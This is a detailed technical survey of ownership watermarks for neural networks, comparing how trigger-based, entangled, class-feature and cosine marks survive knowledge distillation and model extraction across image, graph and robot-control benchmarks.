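The students in these tests were smaller than their teachers, and size alone may affect whether a student keeps the mark. *Practical Black-box Watermark Removal via Knowledge Distillation into Compact Models* reports that small students often fail to preserve a mark even when they do the main task well. On CIFAR-100, distillation into deliberately small networks cut trigger accuracy to zero for two newer marks and to 21.8 percent for a third, while lowering main-task accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Ingrain might therefore have done better with full-sized students, but Yang and colleagues tried only one student design for each dataset.

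Distillation can remove simple triggers even when the student is as large as the teacher. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, an independent study from the same year, used the same architecture for both. The student again started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's top labels on images the teacher had not trained on. The triggers were images with a word stamped on them, images with a fixed noise pattern, and abstract pictures. On MNIST, trigger accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 8.5 and 9.6 percent, and the students lost at most 0.3 points of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy fell to 8.1 percent for the stamped word, 3.4 percent for the noise and 20 percent for the abstract pictures, and the students lost up to 3.7 points of ordinary accuracy.

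The researchers describe all of these as full removals. The last one is doubtful, since an unmarked model would match 20 of 100 abstract pictures only about once in 500 times. They also noticed that more accurate marked models passed less of their mark to the student. They attribute this to poorly trained teachers passing on their biases, including a bias towards the class that the owner assigned to all the stamped images. Ingrain deliberately makes the same trade-off, giving up accuracy to help the mark survive.

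### Certified watermarks and students that start from the marked weights

Some later figures for survival under distillation are far higher, but they come from a different procedure. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, built a trigger-based mark that provably survives any change to the weights up to a certain size. The owner adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all the weights, measures trigger accuracy, repeats this many times and takes the median as the score. If a remover then changes the weights by less than $\epsilon$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the new median cannot fall below the $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ quantile of the owner's original measurements, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

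With $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ both equal to 1, the quantile is 0.16, so the owner sorts the measurements from low to high and takes the one 16 percent of the way up. For a CIFAR-10 network with text stamped on the trigger images, this guaranteed value was 51 percent. It fell to 5 percent at a distance of 1.2. The mark lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points.

In the distillation tests of Bansal and colleagues the student begins as a copy of the marked network and then trains on that network's answers to new images. Trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 passes through the data was:

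| Student trained on | Ordinary trigger-based mark | Certified mark, read from answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Top labels | 29.7% | 81.3% |
| Full probabilities | 81.3% | 100% |

The starting point is a likelier explanation for these numbers than the guarantee. An exact copy already gives the teacher's probabilities, so training on them has nothing to correct. Training on top labels does, because they set the target probability to 1 where the teacher gave less, and the marks weakened more in that case. The guarantee cannot explain the results because the weights moved a distance of about 19 in the first pass alone, far beyond any radius it covers. The ordinary mark, which has no guarantee, also kept 81 to 97 percent of its triggers across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after training on full probabilities.

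A student with fresh random weights has no such head start. The guarantee doesn't cover it either, because its weights will normally be far from the teacher's, and if its architecture is different, the distance can't be measured at all. Bansal and colleagues say that their mark does not resist what they call "ground-up distillation".

### How far single runs can be trusted

One working student without a recognisable mark is enough to disprove a claim that the mark can't be removed, and two teams produced such students in 2019. Estimating how much of a mark survives takes more than one. Yang and colleagues list a single score for each setting, and some scores vary erratically between settings. Students of the CIFAR-10 teacher with ordinary triggers matched 129 triggers at temperature 5, no more than 100 at temperature 10, and 102 at temperature 15. A gap of 30 matches between two of their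 results may therefore be noise, but the gap between 116 and 306 on MNIST is much too large for that.

Repeating an experiment can also expose rare false alarms that a single run would probably miss. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) tests a later mark designed to pass into the student. It repeated its CIFAR-100 experiments with ten random seeds, giving twenty students of marked teachers and twenty of unmarked ones. After one removal attack, the verifier flagged one of the students whose teacher had no mark.

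Results can also differ between laboratories. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* reports removing the mark from students that start from the marked weights. Bansal and colleagues tried to repeat this but had difficulty removing the ordinary mark completely. Without the original code, they could not tell whether the architecture, the training settings or something else was responsible. Ranking marks by how well they survive therefore requires one team to run many marks and attacks under the same conditions.

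## Benchmarks that compare many marks and attacks

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues attacked eleven marks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. The same year, Lee, Song and colleagues attacked eleven trigger-based marks on five image datasets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. They also found that only one of these eleven marks had been tested by its inventors against training a new model on the marked model's answers. It was an entangled mark, designed to withstand this attack. Most of the other inventors had tested fine-tuning or pruning, which start from the marked model's weights.

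### What a benchmark holds fixed

A team that tests its own mark also chooses the attacks, the threshold and the definition of success, and each choice can change the result. *GENIE* (2024) introduces a mark for networks that predict links in graphs. It counts a removal as successful if the model loses no more than 10 percent of its performance, a looser limit than the five-point rule of Lukas and colleagues, and still reports that its mark survived distillation on all seven datasets.

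Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the threshold, the trigger accuracy an owner needs to prove a claim. Lee and colleagues attacked 55 marked models by fine-tuning them. The attack succeeded against 19 of them at a threshold of 10 percent and against 36 at a threshold of 80 percent.

Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold for each mark. They generated 100 random keys, each with 100 secret inputs or message bits, and scored every key on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They fitted a normal distribution to the scores and set the threshold at the score that an unmarked model would exceed 5 percent of the time. For abstract images with random labels on CIFAR-10, the measured threshold agrees well with the binomial formula.

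On ImageNet the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.66 matches. Matches are whole numbers, so a student that matches just one secret image out of 100 counts as marked. An unmarked model that guesses among a thousand classes gets at least one match with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5 percent. This is about twice the intended false-positive rate, because a normal curve fits such rare events badly.

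These thresholds are lenient towards the owner, because a mark could stay above them and still provide too little evidence to accuse anybody. The student had lost nearly every trace of any mark that fell below them.

The benchmark also lets both sides tune their methods. Let $V(d,a)$ be the student's accuracy if an attack with settings $a$ removes a mark with settings $d$, and zero if the attack fails. The two sides settle on

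$$\min_d \max_a V(d,a).$$

Suppose the best attack on a faint version of a mark produces an unmarked student with 93 percent accuracy, and the best attack on a strong version produces one with 90 percent. The owner uses the strong version, so the result is 90 percent. This assumes that the remover knows which attack works best. Without the owner's secret key, a real remover cannot check whether the mark is gone, but could practise on models marked with a different key.

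### Eleven marks and three kinds of student

The marked teachers were a wide ResNet with 94.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 75.5 percent on ImageNet. The students learned from the teachers' answers to the full set of training images, without the true labels. Lukas and colleagues trained them in several ways, three of which they report for all eleven marks:

- Retraining is logit distillation at temperature 1 into a new network with the teacher's architecture.
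- Cross-architecture retraining is the same, except that the student is a DenseNet-121, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers directly.
- Transfer learning starts from a ResNet-101 that Google had trained on a different photo collection. The remover replaces its last layer and trains it on the teacher's answers.

They also tried distillation at higher temperatures and describe the results as similar. The table shows whether each mark resisted, with the CIFAR-10 result first and the ImageNet result second.

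| Mark | Threshold (%) | Retraining | DenseNet-121 | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped square | 7.2 / 0.2 | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Noise pattern | 48.7 / 2.3 | no / no | no / no | no / yes |
| Unrelated images | 14.9 / 0.7 | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Abstract images (Adi) | 15.0 / 0.7 | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Entangled mark | 5.2 / 16.4 | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
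| Frontier Stitching | 53.3 / 71.6 | no / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| BlackMarks | 62.3 / 80.7 | no / no | no / yes | no / yes |
| DeepMarks | 39.6 / 31.8 | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| DeepSigns | 52.5 / 58.5 | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Uchida | 58.0 / 58.2 | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| DAWN | 16.4 / 0.6 | yes / no | yes / no | yes / no |

Six of the eleven marks failed against all three attacks on both datasets. These include the three weight-based marks (DeepMarks, DeepSigns and Uchida), which a student with fresh weights would not be expected to inherit. DAWN was the only mark to survive all three attacks on a dataset, and it did so only on CIFAR-10. Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, a form of further training that makes a model less confident, removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

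Two entries in the table are uncertain because the paper's text conflicts with its results table. In the text, Lukas and colleagues count BlackMarks among the marks that resisted retraining, and they write that transfer learning removed every mark on CIFAR-10, which would include DAWN. The entries here follow the results table.

Several of the successes are also weaker evidence of a mark's survival than they appear. A "yes" can mean either that the mark survived or that the student lost more than five points of accuracy, because the attack fails in both cases. Frontier Stitching uses adversarial examples as secret inputs and their true classes as the prearranged answers. Any model that resists adversarial examples will give many of those answers even if it did not inherit the mark, so the threshold is high.

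DAWN protects only a model behind an API. The owner leaves the model unchanged but returns wrong answers to one or two percent of queries, which then serve as triggers. The student's training data therefore include the triggers and their wrong answers, whereas the triggers of the other marks never appear among the queries. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the wrong answers, so DAWN does not protect against laundering. Even behind an API, a variant of retraining designed to defeat DAWN removed the mark on both datasets.

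Removers did not need the full five-point allowance. With the best attack of any kind, they lost less than one point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they lost three points against the entangled mark and at most two against the others.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to the teacher too. Lukas and colleagues noticed that marks that give every secret image the same wrong label sometimes made the teacher unlearn a whole class. An owner would easily notice this on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so the researchers recommend reporting accuracy for each class.

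### What a different architecture added

Testing eleven marks on two datasets gives 22 comparisons between ordinary retraining, where the student has the teacher's architecture, and retraining with a DenseNet-121 student. The outcome differed in two of them. The DenseNet removed the entangled mark on CIFAR-10, which had resisted ordinary retraining, but did not remove BlackMarks on ImageNet, which ordinary retraining had removed. If the text is right that BlackMarks resisted ordinary retraining, switching to the DenseNet removed two marks on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.

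The effect is small mainly because most marks had already disappeared from students with the same architecture. The entangled mark on ImageNet is more informative, since it survived in both kinds of retrained student and only transfer learning removed it. The transfer student also had a different architecture from its teacher, but the DenseNet result suggests that this difference did not remove the mark. Lukas and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that the mark sits in the simple visual features of the early layers, which a pretrained student already has and does not relearn from the teacher.

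A mismatch can also affect how well the student learns the task. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for graph neural networks, which work on data such as citation networks, where nodes are papers and links are citations. Each layer updates the numbers that describe a node by combining them with those of its neighbours, and the last layer assigns the node a class. The benchmark paired three common architectures (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) as teacher and student, without any marks, and measured how often the two gave test nodes the same class.

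On Cora, a citation network, the worst mismatched pair agreed on 83.3 percent of nodes, about four points less than the matched pair. On Computers, a network of products that people buy together, a GCN teacher agreed with a GCN student on 75.8 percent of nodes and with a GraphSAGE student on only 45.9 percent, although the results varied widely over three runs. On the RomanEmpire graph, the GraphSAGE student copied a GCN teacher better than the GCN student did, with 82.7 percent agreement compared with 63.1 percent. A remover who changes the architecture may therefore get a worse or better copy, depending on the data.

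### A graph mark that three teams tested

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* reported in 2021 that its mark passed to students almost intact. To mark a node classifier, the owner picks 15 percent of the training nodes, sets 20 or 35 features of each to a fixed value, and trains the network to put these nodes in one class. The student had the teacher's architecture and learned from half of the test nodes. Across two citation networks and three architectures, trigger accuracy was between 96.2 and 99.2 percent for the teachers and between 99.0 and 99.6 percent for the students. The thresholds for detecting the mark, derived from ten marked and ten unmarked models, were near 50 percent.

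The results on images were very different. The stamped square also combines a fixed pattern with a single label, but no student kept it. One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that the graph trigger consists of features that ordinary nodes also have. In a citation network, the features record which words a paper contains, so ordinary queries may activate part of the trigger.

Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, found the opposite when they compared this 2021 mark with a new one of their own. Students inherited only the new mark. Both teams had an interest in promoting their own marks.

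Zhao and colleagues repeated the 2021 distillation test in their benchmark. They trained GCN students from random weights on the softened outputs of GCN teachers for half of the test nodes, with five random seeds on each of five graphs. The table gives the students' median trigger accuracies, and the floor is the score of an untrained network.

| Graph | Accuracy of teacher / student | Teacher's trigger accuracy | Student's trigger accuracy | Floor |
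|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 55.8% / 45.4% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Photo | 87.2% / 86.6% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 10% |
| PubMed | 77.8% / 77.2% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| CiteSeer | 69.2% / 68.6% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| RomanEmpire | 43.2% / 31.6% | 100% | 0% | 7.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mark passes to students where the teacher's training is stable, but that this depends on the dataset. The 70 percent on Computers supports the first half of that conclusion, but two of the five runs there complicate it. In those runs, training the mark and the task together had ruined the teacher, which gave every node the same label and was less than 10 percent accurate. Its student learned to give every node that label too. Since all the triggers share one label, such a student can match them without having inherited the mark.

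Without those two runs the median is still 70 percent, but only three students remain, with scores of 80, 70 and 30 percent. Judged by trigger accuracy alone, the students of the two worthless teachers would have counted as successes for the mark. A single run could have produced any of these results.

The evidence that the mark fails to transfer is weaker than the zeros suggest. CiteSeer is one of the graphs on which the 2021 study found nearly complete transfer. Zhao and colleagues describe their test as an exact replay, but they put the trigger on 1 percent of nodes, while the original used 15 percent, or about 100 training nodes on CiteSeer. In the benchmark's main experiments, the average trigger accuracy over three runs on CiteSeer and PubMed was always 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, as would be expected if each run had a single trigger and scored either 0 or 100. If so, the zero on CiteSeer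 and the 100 on PubMed are both weak evidence.

Scores on RomanEmpire are finer-grained, so a score of zero there is better evidence that the mark disappeared. But the student was 11.6 points less accurate than its teacher, so this would not count as a successful removal under the five-point rule of Lukas and colleagues.

The floor is also a weak control because it comes from an untrained network, whereas the innocent models that an owner might wrongly accuse have all been trained. When all triggers share one label, a trained model's bias toward or against that label can change its score substantially. In the 2021 study, ten unmarked networks that classified chemical compounds scored from 0.7 to 14.9 percent on the secret graphs. Students of unmarked teachers would make a better comparison.

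### Scores on the teacher and on the student

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used twelve extraction attacks and tested every mark on both the teacher and the students. On the Computers dataset, four marks scored 100 percent on the teacher. On the students, the 2021 backdoor mark fell to 59.2 percent (55 in the appendix), and the three that the benchmark calls RandomWM, SurviveWM and ImperceptibleWM fell to 14.7, 10 and 0 percent respectively.

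Whether the backdoor mark survived depended more on the graph than on the attack. On AmazonRatings, a graph of products with five rating classes, the students' trigger accuracy was at least 66 percent after ten of the twelve attacks. On RomanEmpire, it was below 9 percent after ten of the twelve.

SurviveWM shows why trigger match rates should be compared with random guessing. Its students matched about 34 percent of the triggers on PubMed, 12 percent on Photo and 7 percent on a network of computer scientists. Random guessing would score 33.3, 12.5 and 6.7 percent, because these graphs have three, eight and fifteen classes. The higher rate on PubMed is therefore not evidence that the mark survived better there. On all eight graphs with detailed results, eleven of the twelve attacks produced students within about three percentage points of chance, and the twelfth produced students that matched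 none of the triggers.

SurviveWM's inventors designed it for networks that classify whole graphs and reported that it survived extraction. Zhao and colleagues therefore retested it on MSRC-9, one of the original datasets, with the original settings, ten seeds and all twelve attacks. Trigger accuracy was 88.2 percent for the teachers but 5.9 percent for the median student, which is below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight classes. According to Zhao and colleagues, the published survival rate of more than 0.9 described the teacher, and nobody had shown it for the student.

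That rate is the share of trials in which a model matches more triggers than both an unmarked model and a random one. It was 1.00 for the teachers in the new test and 0.42 for the students. A student that had inherited nothing would still come first in about a third of trials if all three models were equally good at guessing. The students averaged only 0.22 across the nine attacks that used real graphs. The three attacks with artificial queries raised the overall average because their students matched 41 to 47 percent of the triggers and beat both comparison models with every seed.

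## Marks designed to pass into the student

A mark meant to reach a student trained on ordinary queries has to affect the teacher's ordinary answers, as ingrain does. Later designs change how the teacher represents its secret inputs, choose different secret inputs, or alter every answer the teacher gives.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why an ordinary trigger disappears with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. With $R$ for the function that replaces negative values with zero, the marked network computes

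$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1$$

and answers 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the correct rule. For $x_2 = -1$ it equals $x_1$, so the answer is 1 as arranged. A student that saw only ordinary inputs learned $0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1$, which is nearly the correct rule. At $x_2 = -1$ its score is at most −0.04, so it answers 0 and the mark is gone.

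The unit $R(x_2+2)$ contributes to both the ordinary answers and the mark, so sharing a unit is not enough for a mark to survive distillation. The unit's behavior on secret inputs must also be predictable from ordinary inputs. In trained networks, the two tasks often use different units. Jia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 32 hidden units and found that digits with a white square in the corner activated fewer units than ordinary digits, and different ones.

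Their remedy is to make the network represent secret images and ordinary images alike. The owner takes images of one class, adds a small patch to each and labels them all as another class, the target. Training then pushes the internal representations of these secret images towards those of genuine target-class images. To measure how well the two groups mix, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that a layer computes for image $i$, and $g_i$ is the group the image belongs to (secret or genuine), the loss over $N$ images is

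$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; g_j=g_i} e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/T}}.$$

If a neighbour is drawn at random for each image, with closer ones more likely to be drawn, the fraction is the probability that the neighbour comes from the image's own group. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours close neighbours.

Take a secret image with just two neighbours, and let $T = 1$. If another secret image lies at squared distance 1 and a genuine one at squared distance 4, the fraction is 0.95 and the image adds 0.05 to the sum. If both lie at distance 1, the fraction is 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high value therefore means that the groups overlap. Most uses of this loss try to keep it low so that classes stay apart, but here the owner wants it high and subtracts it from the ordinary classification loss:

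$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l.$$

The sum runs over several layers, and $\kappa$ sets how much task accuracy the owner will risk for a stronger mark. The owner trains the network on ordinary batches with $\kappa = 0$ and periodically on a batch that combines secret and target-class images.

To test the mark, Jia and colleagues trained students with the teacher's architecture on the teacher's answers to its own training inputs. The table gives the students' trigger accuracy minus that of an unmarked model. The last column shows how much less accurate the entangled teacher was than a teacher with an ordinary mark.

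| Task | Student, ordinary mark | Student, entangled mark | Teacher's accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Speech Commands | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |

The mark survived less well in ResNets, whose connections carry each block's input directly to its output. Jia and colleagues explain that secret and genuine images already share few features, and that these connections make it harder for the network to merge the two. On CIFAR-10 the mark was weak even in the teacher, which scored only 25.7 percent on it, and the student kept most of that.

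They calculate that an owner needs fewer than 100 queries to claim any of these students with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent standard is lenient, and the calculation treats the answers as independent even though all the secret images have the same label.

### Three measurements of the same mark

Lukas and colleagues found in their benchmark that the entangled mark resisted retraining but not transfer learning. Two later studies tested the mark again on CIFAR-10, also with ResNet-18 as teacher and student. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues) reports an average trigger accuracy of 40.8 percent in the students, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs, while *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.7 percent.

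Both teams' teachers gave the arranged answer to nearly every trigger, so the teachers' scores do not explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues used the teacher's training images as queries, while Xiao and colleagues used 25,000 queries, most of them photographs from outside the task. The students that kept less of the mark also classified more accurately (93.9 percent compared with 89.2 percent). Neither study isolated the cause of the gap. An owner can therefore learn little from an entangled mark's survival rate without knowing the queries, the training settings and the student's accuracy.

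### Marking a class instead of single images

Someone who copies a model can keep training the copy. Xiao and colleagues tested existing marks against this sequence by copying marked CIFAR-10 models through their answers, then training the copies further with a method aimed at entangled marks. Trigger accuracy fell from 99.7 to 5.9 percent for the entangled mark and from 99.2 to 4.8 percent for MEA-Defender, a 2024 design whose secret images combine pictures from two classes. The copies lost less than one point of accuracy. Unmarked models scored 17.5 percent on the entangled mark's triggers, so a verifier would have found no evidence of that mark in the copy.

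Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to how owners make the secret inputs. Each is an ordinary image, altered and given a new label, so the network has to learn a boundary between the original and the altered version. Further training can move that boundary with little effect on the rest of the task.

Their class-feature watermark avoids such pairs. The owner collects real examples from several classes unrelated to the task and gives them all one label. For CIFAR-10, these were 150 photographs from ten unrelated classes of CIFAR-100. None of them has an unaltered copy with a different label. The network's grouping of these examples into one class identifies the owner, since an unmarked network would not be expected to group them this way.

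The label alone does not reliably carry the mark into a copy. CIFAR-10 students trained this way gave only 57 percent of the secret images the arranged label. Xiao and colleagues therefore fine-tune the teacher with two extra loss terms. One raises the cosine similarity between the average representations of secret and ordinary images, layer by layer. It raised the students' rate to 92 percent and lowered the teacher's accuracy by 0.4 points. Replacing it with the soft nearest neighbour loss gave a rate of only 73 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

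They supported the similarity term with a proof for linear models. It shows that a student cannot reconstruct the teacher's outputs on the secret inputs if the teacher's outputs on the queries are all at right angles to them. They also compared several marks and backdoors using the lowest similarity found in any layer. Survival dropped sharply when this value was below about 0.3.

The other term keeps the secret images close together in the student's representations. It penalises differences between them along the directions in which ordinary images vary most, because copying distorts representations mainly along those directions. The derivation assumes that the student is a slightly adjusted version of the teacher, which isn't true of a student with fresh weights. Even so, the secret images stayed much more tightly grouped in the students when the owner used this term.

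After removal training, secret images that leave the arranged label tend to move together to one other label, so Xiao and colleagues add the shares of secret images assigned to each of the two labels to get the verification score in the table. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher.

| Task | Unmarked model | Student | Student after removal training | Accuracy of teacher / student |
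|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 93.3% / 89.3% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.7% | 85.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% / 80.6% |
| Imagenette | 11.4% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 85.4% / 86.0% |
| DBPedia (text) | 15.4% | 97.3% | 88.7% | 98.0% / 95.2% |
| Speech Commands | 8.7% | 95.0% | 82.1% | 97.0% / 96.5% |

All five students meet the five-point accuracy rule and still carry a strong mark. With a second extraction method, the score after removal training fell as low as 64.7 percent on CIFAR-20, in a student about nine points less accurate than its teacher. The paper's summary, however, gives 70.15 percent as the minimum.

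Counting two labels makes the test easier to pass. An owner who chose the second label after seeing a suspect's answers would gain matches just from that choice. Xiao and colleagues say the owner can predict the second label from the teacher's internal representations. Owners should commit to that label before seeing the answers. When only the arranged label was counted, the students scored between 56 and 73 percent after removal training, still far above the unmarked models.

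### Students smaller than the teacher

Most of these tests used students as large as their teachers. *Practical Black-box Watermark Removal via Knowledge Distillation into Compact Models* used deliberately small students and reduced two marks to zero on CIFAR-100, including the entangled mark. Jia and colleagues had measured 21.6 percent for the entangled mark in full-sized students on that dataset, and Zhu and colleagues 16 percent, so the smaller size may have removed the little that usually remains. According to the preprint, a small network has room for the features of the main task but not for the extra ones that encode the mark. It reports the effect in both ResNet and VGG networks.

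The class-feature watermark was not among the three marks in that study, but Xiao and colleagues paired ResNet-18, VGG19 and MobileNet as teacher and student in every combination on CIFAR-10 and report that the architecture made little difference. MobileNet has far fewer weights than the other two, so a moderately smaller student can evidently keep this mark. It is an open question whether a student built as small as the task allows would keep it.

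### A signal in every answer

A copier can also use ensemble distillation, which trains a student on the average of several models' outputs. This often produces a better student than a single teacher would, and it also dilutes marks. Suppose a teacher protected by DAWN, which returns wrong answers to a small share of queries, gives "automobile" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a frog, while three unmarked teachers give it 0.02. The average is 0.24, so the student learns "frog". If all four teachers carry marks, their secret answers differ, so averaging still dilutes each mark.

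Charette, Chu and colleagues, in *Cosine Model Watermarking against Ensemble Distillation*, use a mark that averaging shrinks but does not overrule. The owner's key consists of a target class, a frequency $f$ and a random direction $v$ of length 1. An input $x$, written as a list of pixel values, has the position $p(x) = v \cdot x$ along that direction. If $q_i$ is the network's own probability for class $i$ and there are $m$ classes, the model reports

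$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i + \varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\cos(f\,p(x))\bigr)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

for the target class and

$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i + \varepsilon\,\bigl(1-\cos(f\,p(x))\bigr)/(m-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

for each of the others. The probabilities still add up to 1. As $p(x)$ increases from one image to another, the target probability rises and falls in a regular wave, and the other probabilities move the opposite way. The owner also trains the network with these altered outputs, so that it can adapt to them.

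With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a true probability of 0.90 appears as a value between 0.82 and 0.91. If the copier averages this teacher with seven unmarked ones, the wave is one eighth as high, about 0.01 from trough to crest, but its frequency is unchanged. A student that closely reproduces the averages has to reproduce the wave too. Charette and colleagues prove bounds in which the signal at the owner's frequency gets stronger as the student's error on the averaged outputs shrinks.

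To look for the mark, the owner sends the suspect model inputs from the student's training data, which an API provider may have stored as past queries. The owner discards answers with a low probability for the target class and plots the remaining probabilities against $p(x)$. Because the values of $p(x)$ are unevenly spaced, Charette and colleagues use the Lomb–Scargle periodogram to measure how strongly each frequency is present. The score is the average strength in a narrow band around $f$ divided by the average elsewhere. Someone who tries a different direction $v$ sees only noise. In the researchers' experience, about 100 answers are enough for a student of one teacher, and 1,000 for a student of eight.

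On CIFAR-10, they compared the cosine mark with DAWN and with a fingerprinting method. For each marked teacher, they took 110 students, ten of which had learned from that teacher, and ranked them by signal strength. With one or two teachers, the cosine mark and DAWN separated those ten from the rest about equally well. With four or eight, the cosine mark did clearly better, though it needed a larger $\varepsilon$. The accuracy of every marked teacher was within 1 percent of that of unmarked ones.

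The experiment covers only ResNet-18 students and does not include entangled marks, even though the paper argues that averaging weakens them. A good ranking does not give an owner a threshold for accusing a single suspect. The owner also needs the suspect's probabilities, which many APIs do not return. A formula applied to the network's output adds the wave, so someone with the weights could probably skip that step. The cosine mark is therefore better suited to extraction than to laundering.

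### A robot-control mark and a student that was not new

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that their mark, GuardVLA, survived distillation perfectly. It protects models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The owner embeds the mark by fine-tuning the model on camera images that contain a hidden six-bit message. To verify it, the owner replaces two parts of the suspect model, the projector that passes visual features to the language model and the part that produces actions, with specially trained substitutes. One substitute is a classifier that estimates the probability that the model carries the mark. The owner uses this method rather than reading the mark from the robot's behaviour because wrong movements in response to a trigger could be dangerous.

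After distillation that probability was still 100 percent, while success on the robot tasks fell from 96.8 to 93.2 percent. However, the student and teacher both started as the same marked model, rather than the student starting from fresh weights. The student therefore gave exactly the same answers as its teacher before distillation began, as in the distillation tests of Bansal and colleagues. It then trained for 400 steps, compared with the 150,000 used to put the mark in, and it trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

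The result shows resistance to light fine-tuning, but not whether the mark would survive distillation into a new network. Verification would also be difficult in that case, because the substitute projector requires visual features in the form that the marked model produces, and a student with fresh weights or another architecture would produce different ones.

### What the marks cost

The most visible drawback of these marks is lower accuracy, and the size of the drop varies widely between designs. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an unmarked ResNet-18 was 93.6 percent accurate. The class-feature watermark lowered this by 0.3 points, the entangled mark by 1.6 and MEA-Defender by 7.6. A margin-based mark, which trains the network to keep giving a few images the wrong labels even when someone perturbs the images, lowered it by 19.8 points. Zhu and colleagues measured 85.7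 percent for a model with the margin-based mark, 12 points more than Xiao and colleagues did, so part of that loss depends on the training settings. On the larger photographs of Imagenette, the class-feature watermark lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

Tying a mark to ordinary features also raises the risk of false claims, because independently trained models have those features too. Jia and colleagues give the example of a patch that adds a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1. Any competent model might read the result as a 7, so a mark with that target would flag independently trained models as copies. They choose the patch's position automatically to avoid such cases.

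Secret inputs that are too unfamiliar create the opposite problem, a risk of false ownership claims. Xiao and colleagues warn that unmarked models may put all such inputs in one class, as the findings of Kang and colleagues would suggest. Xiao and colleagues claim ownership only if a measure of similarity between the secret and ordinary data exceeds 0.98. When Sun and colleagues left out the substitute projector and relied on the classifier alone, the classifier gave an official, unmarked robot model a 98 percent probability of carrying the mark.

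Zhu and colleagues argue that marks based on wrong answers have another drawback, which accuracy on normal images does not reveal. Such a mark teaches the network to link some small feature to a wrong class, and an attacker can exploit that link without knowing the secret pattern. The researchers tested two attacks on Imagenette. One applied a single pattern of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5 percent of the picture, to every image. The other altered at most 50 pixels, chosen separately for each image. The table shows how often the attacks changed the model's answer.

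| Model | Accuracy | Same pattern for all images | Separate pattern per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Entangled mark | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Certified mark (Bansal) | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Margin-based mark | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Mark by Zhu and colleagues | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

For a company whose model filters content or checks identities, this could matter more than losing a point of accuracy. The margin-based mark looks safer partly because its training includes perturbed secret images. When Zhu and colleagues also trained an unmarked model against perturbations, it was consistently more robust than the marked one.

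The same study suggests that marks often survive distillation for the same reason that they harm the model. Zhu and colleagues made a deliberately crude mark by relabelling unaltered images of one CIFAR-100 class as another class. When they trained the teacher on these images after every ordinary batch, its students had a higher trigger accuracy than with any of the established marks. In the extreme case, the teacher stopped recognising the first class, which lowered its overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

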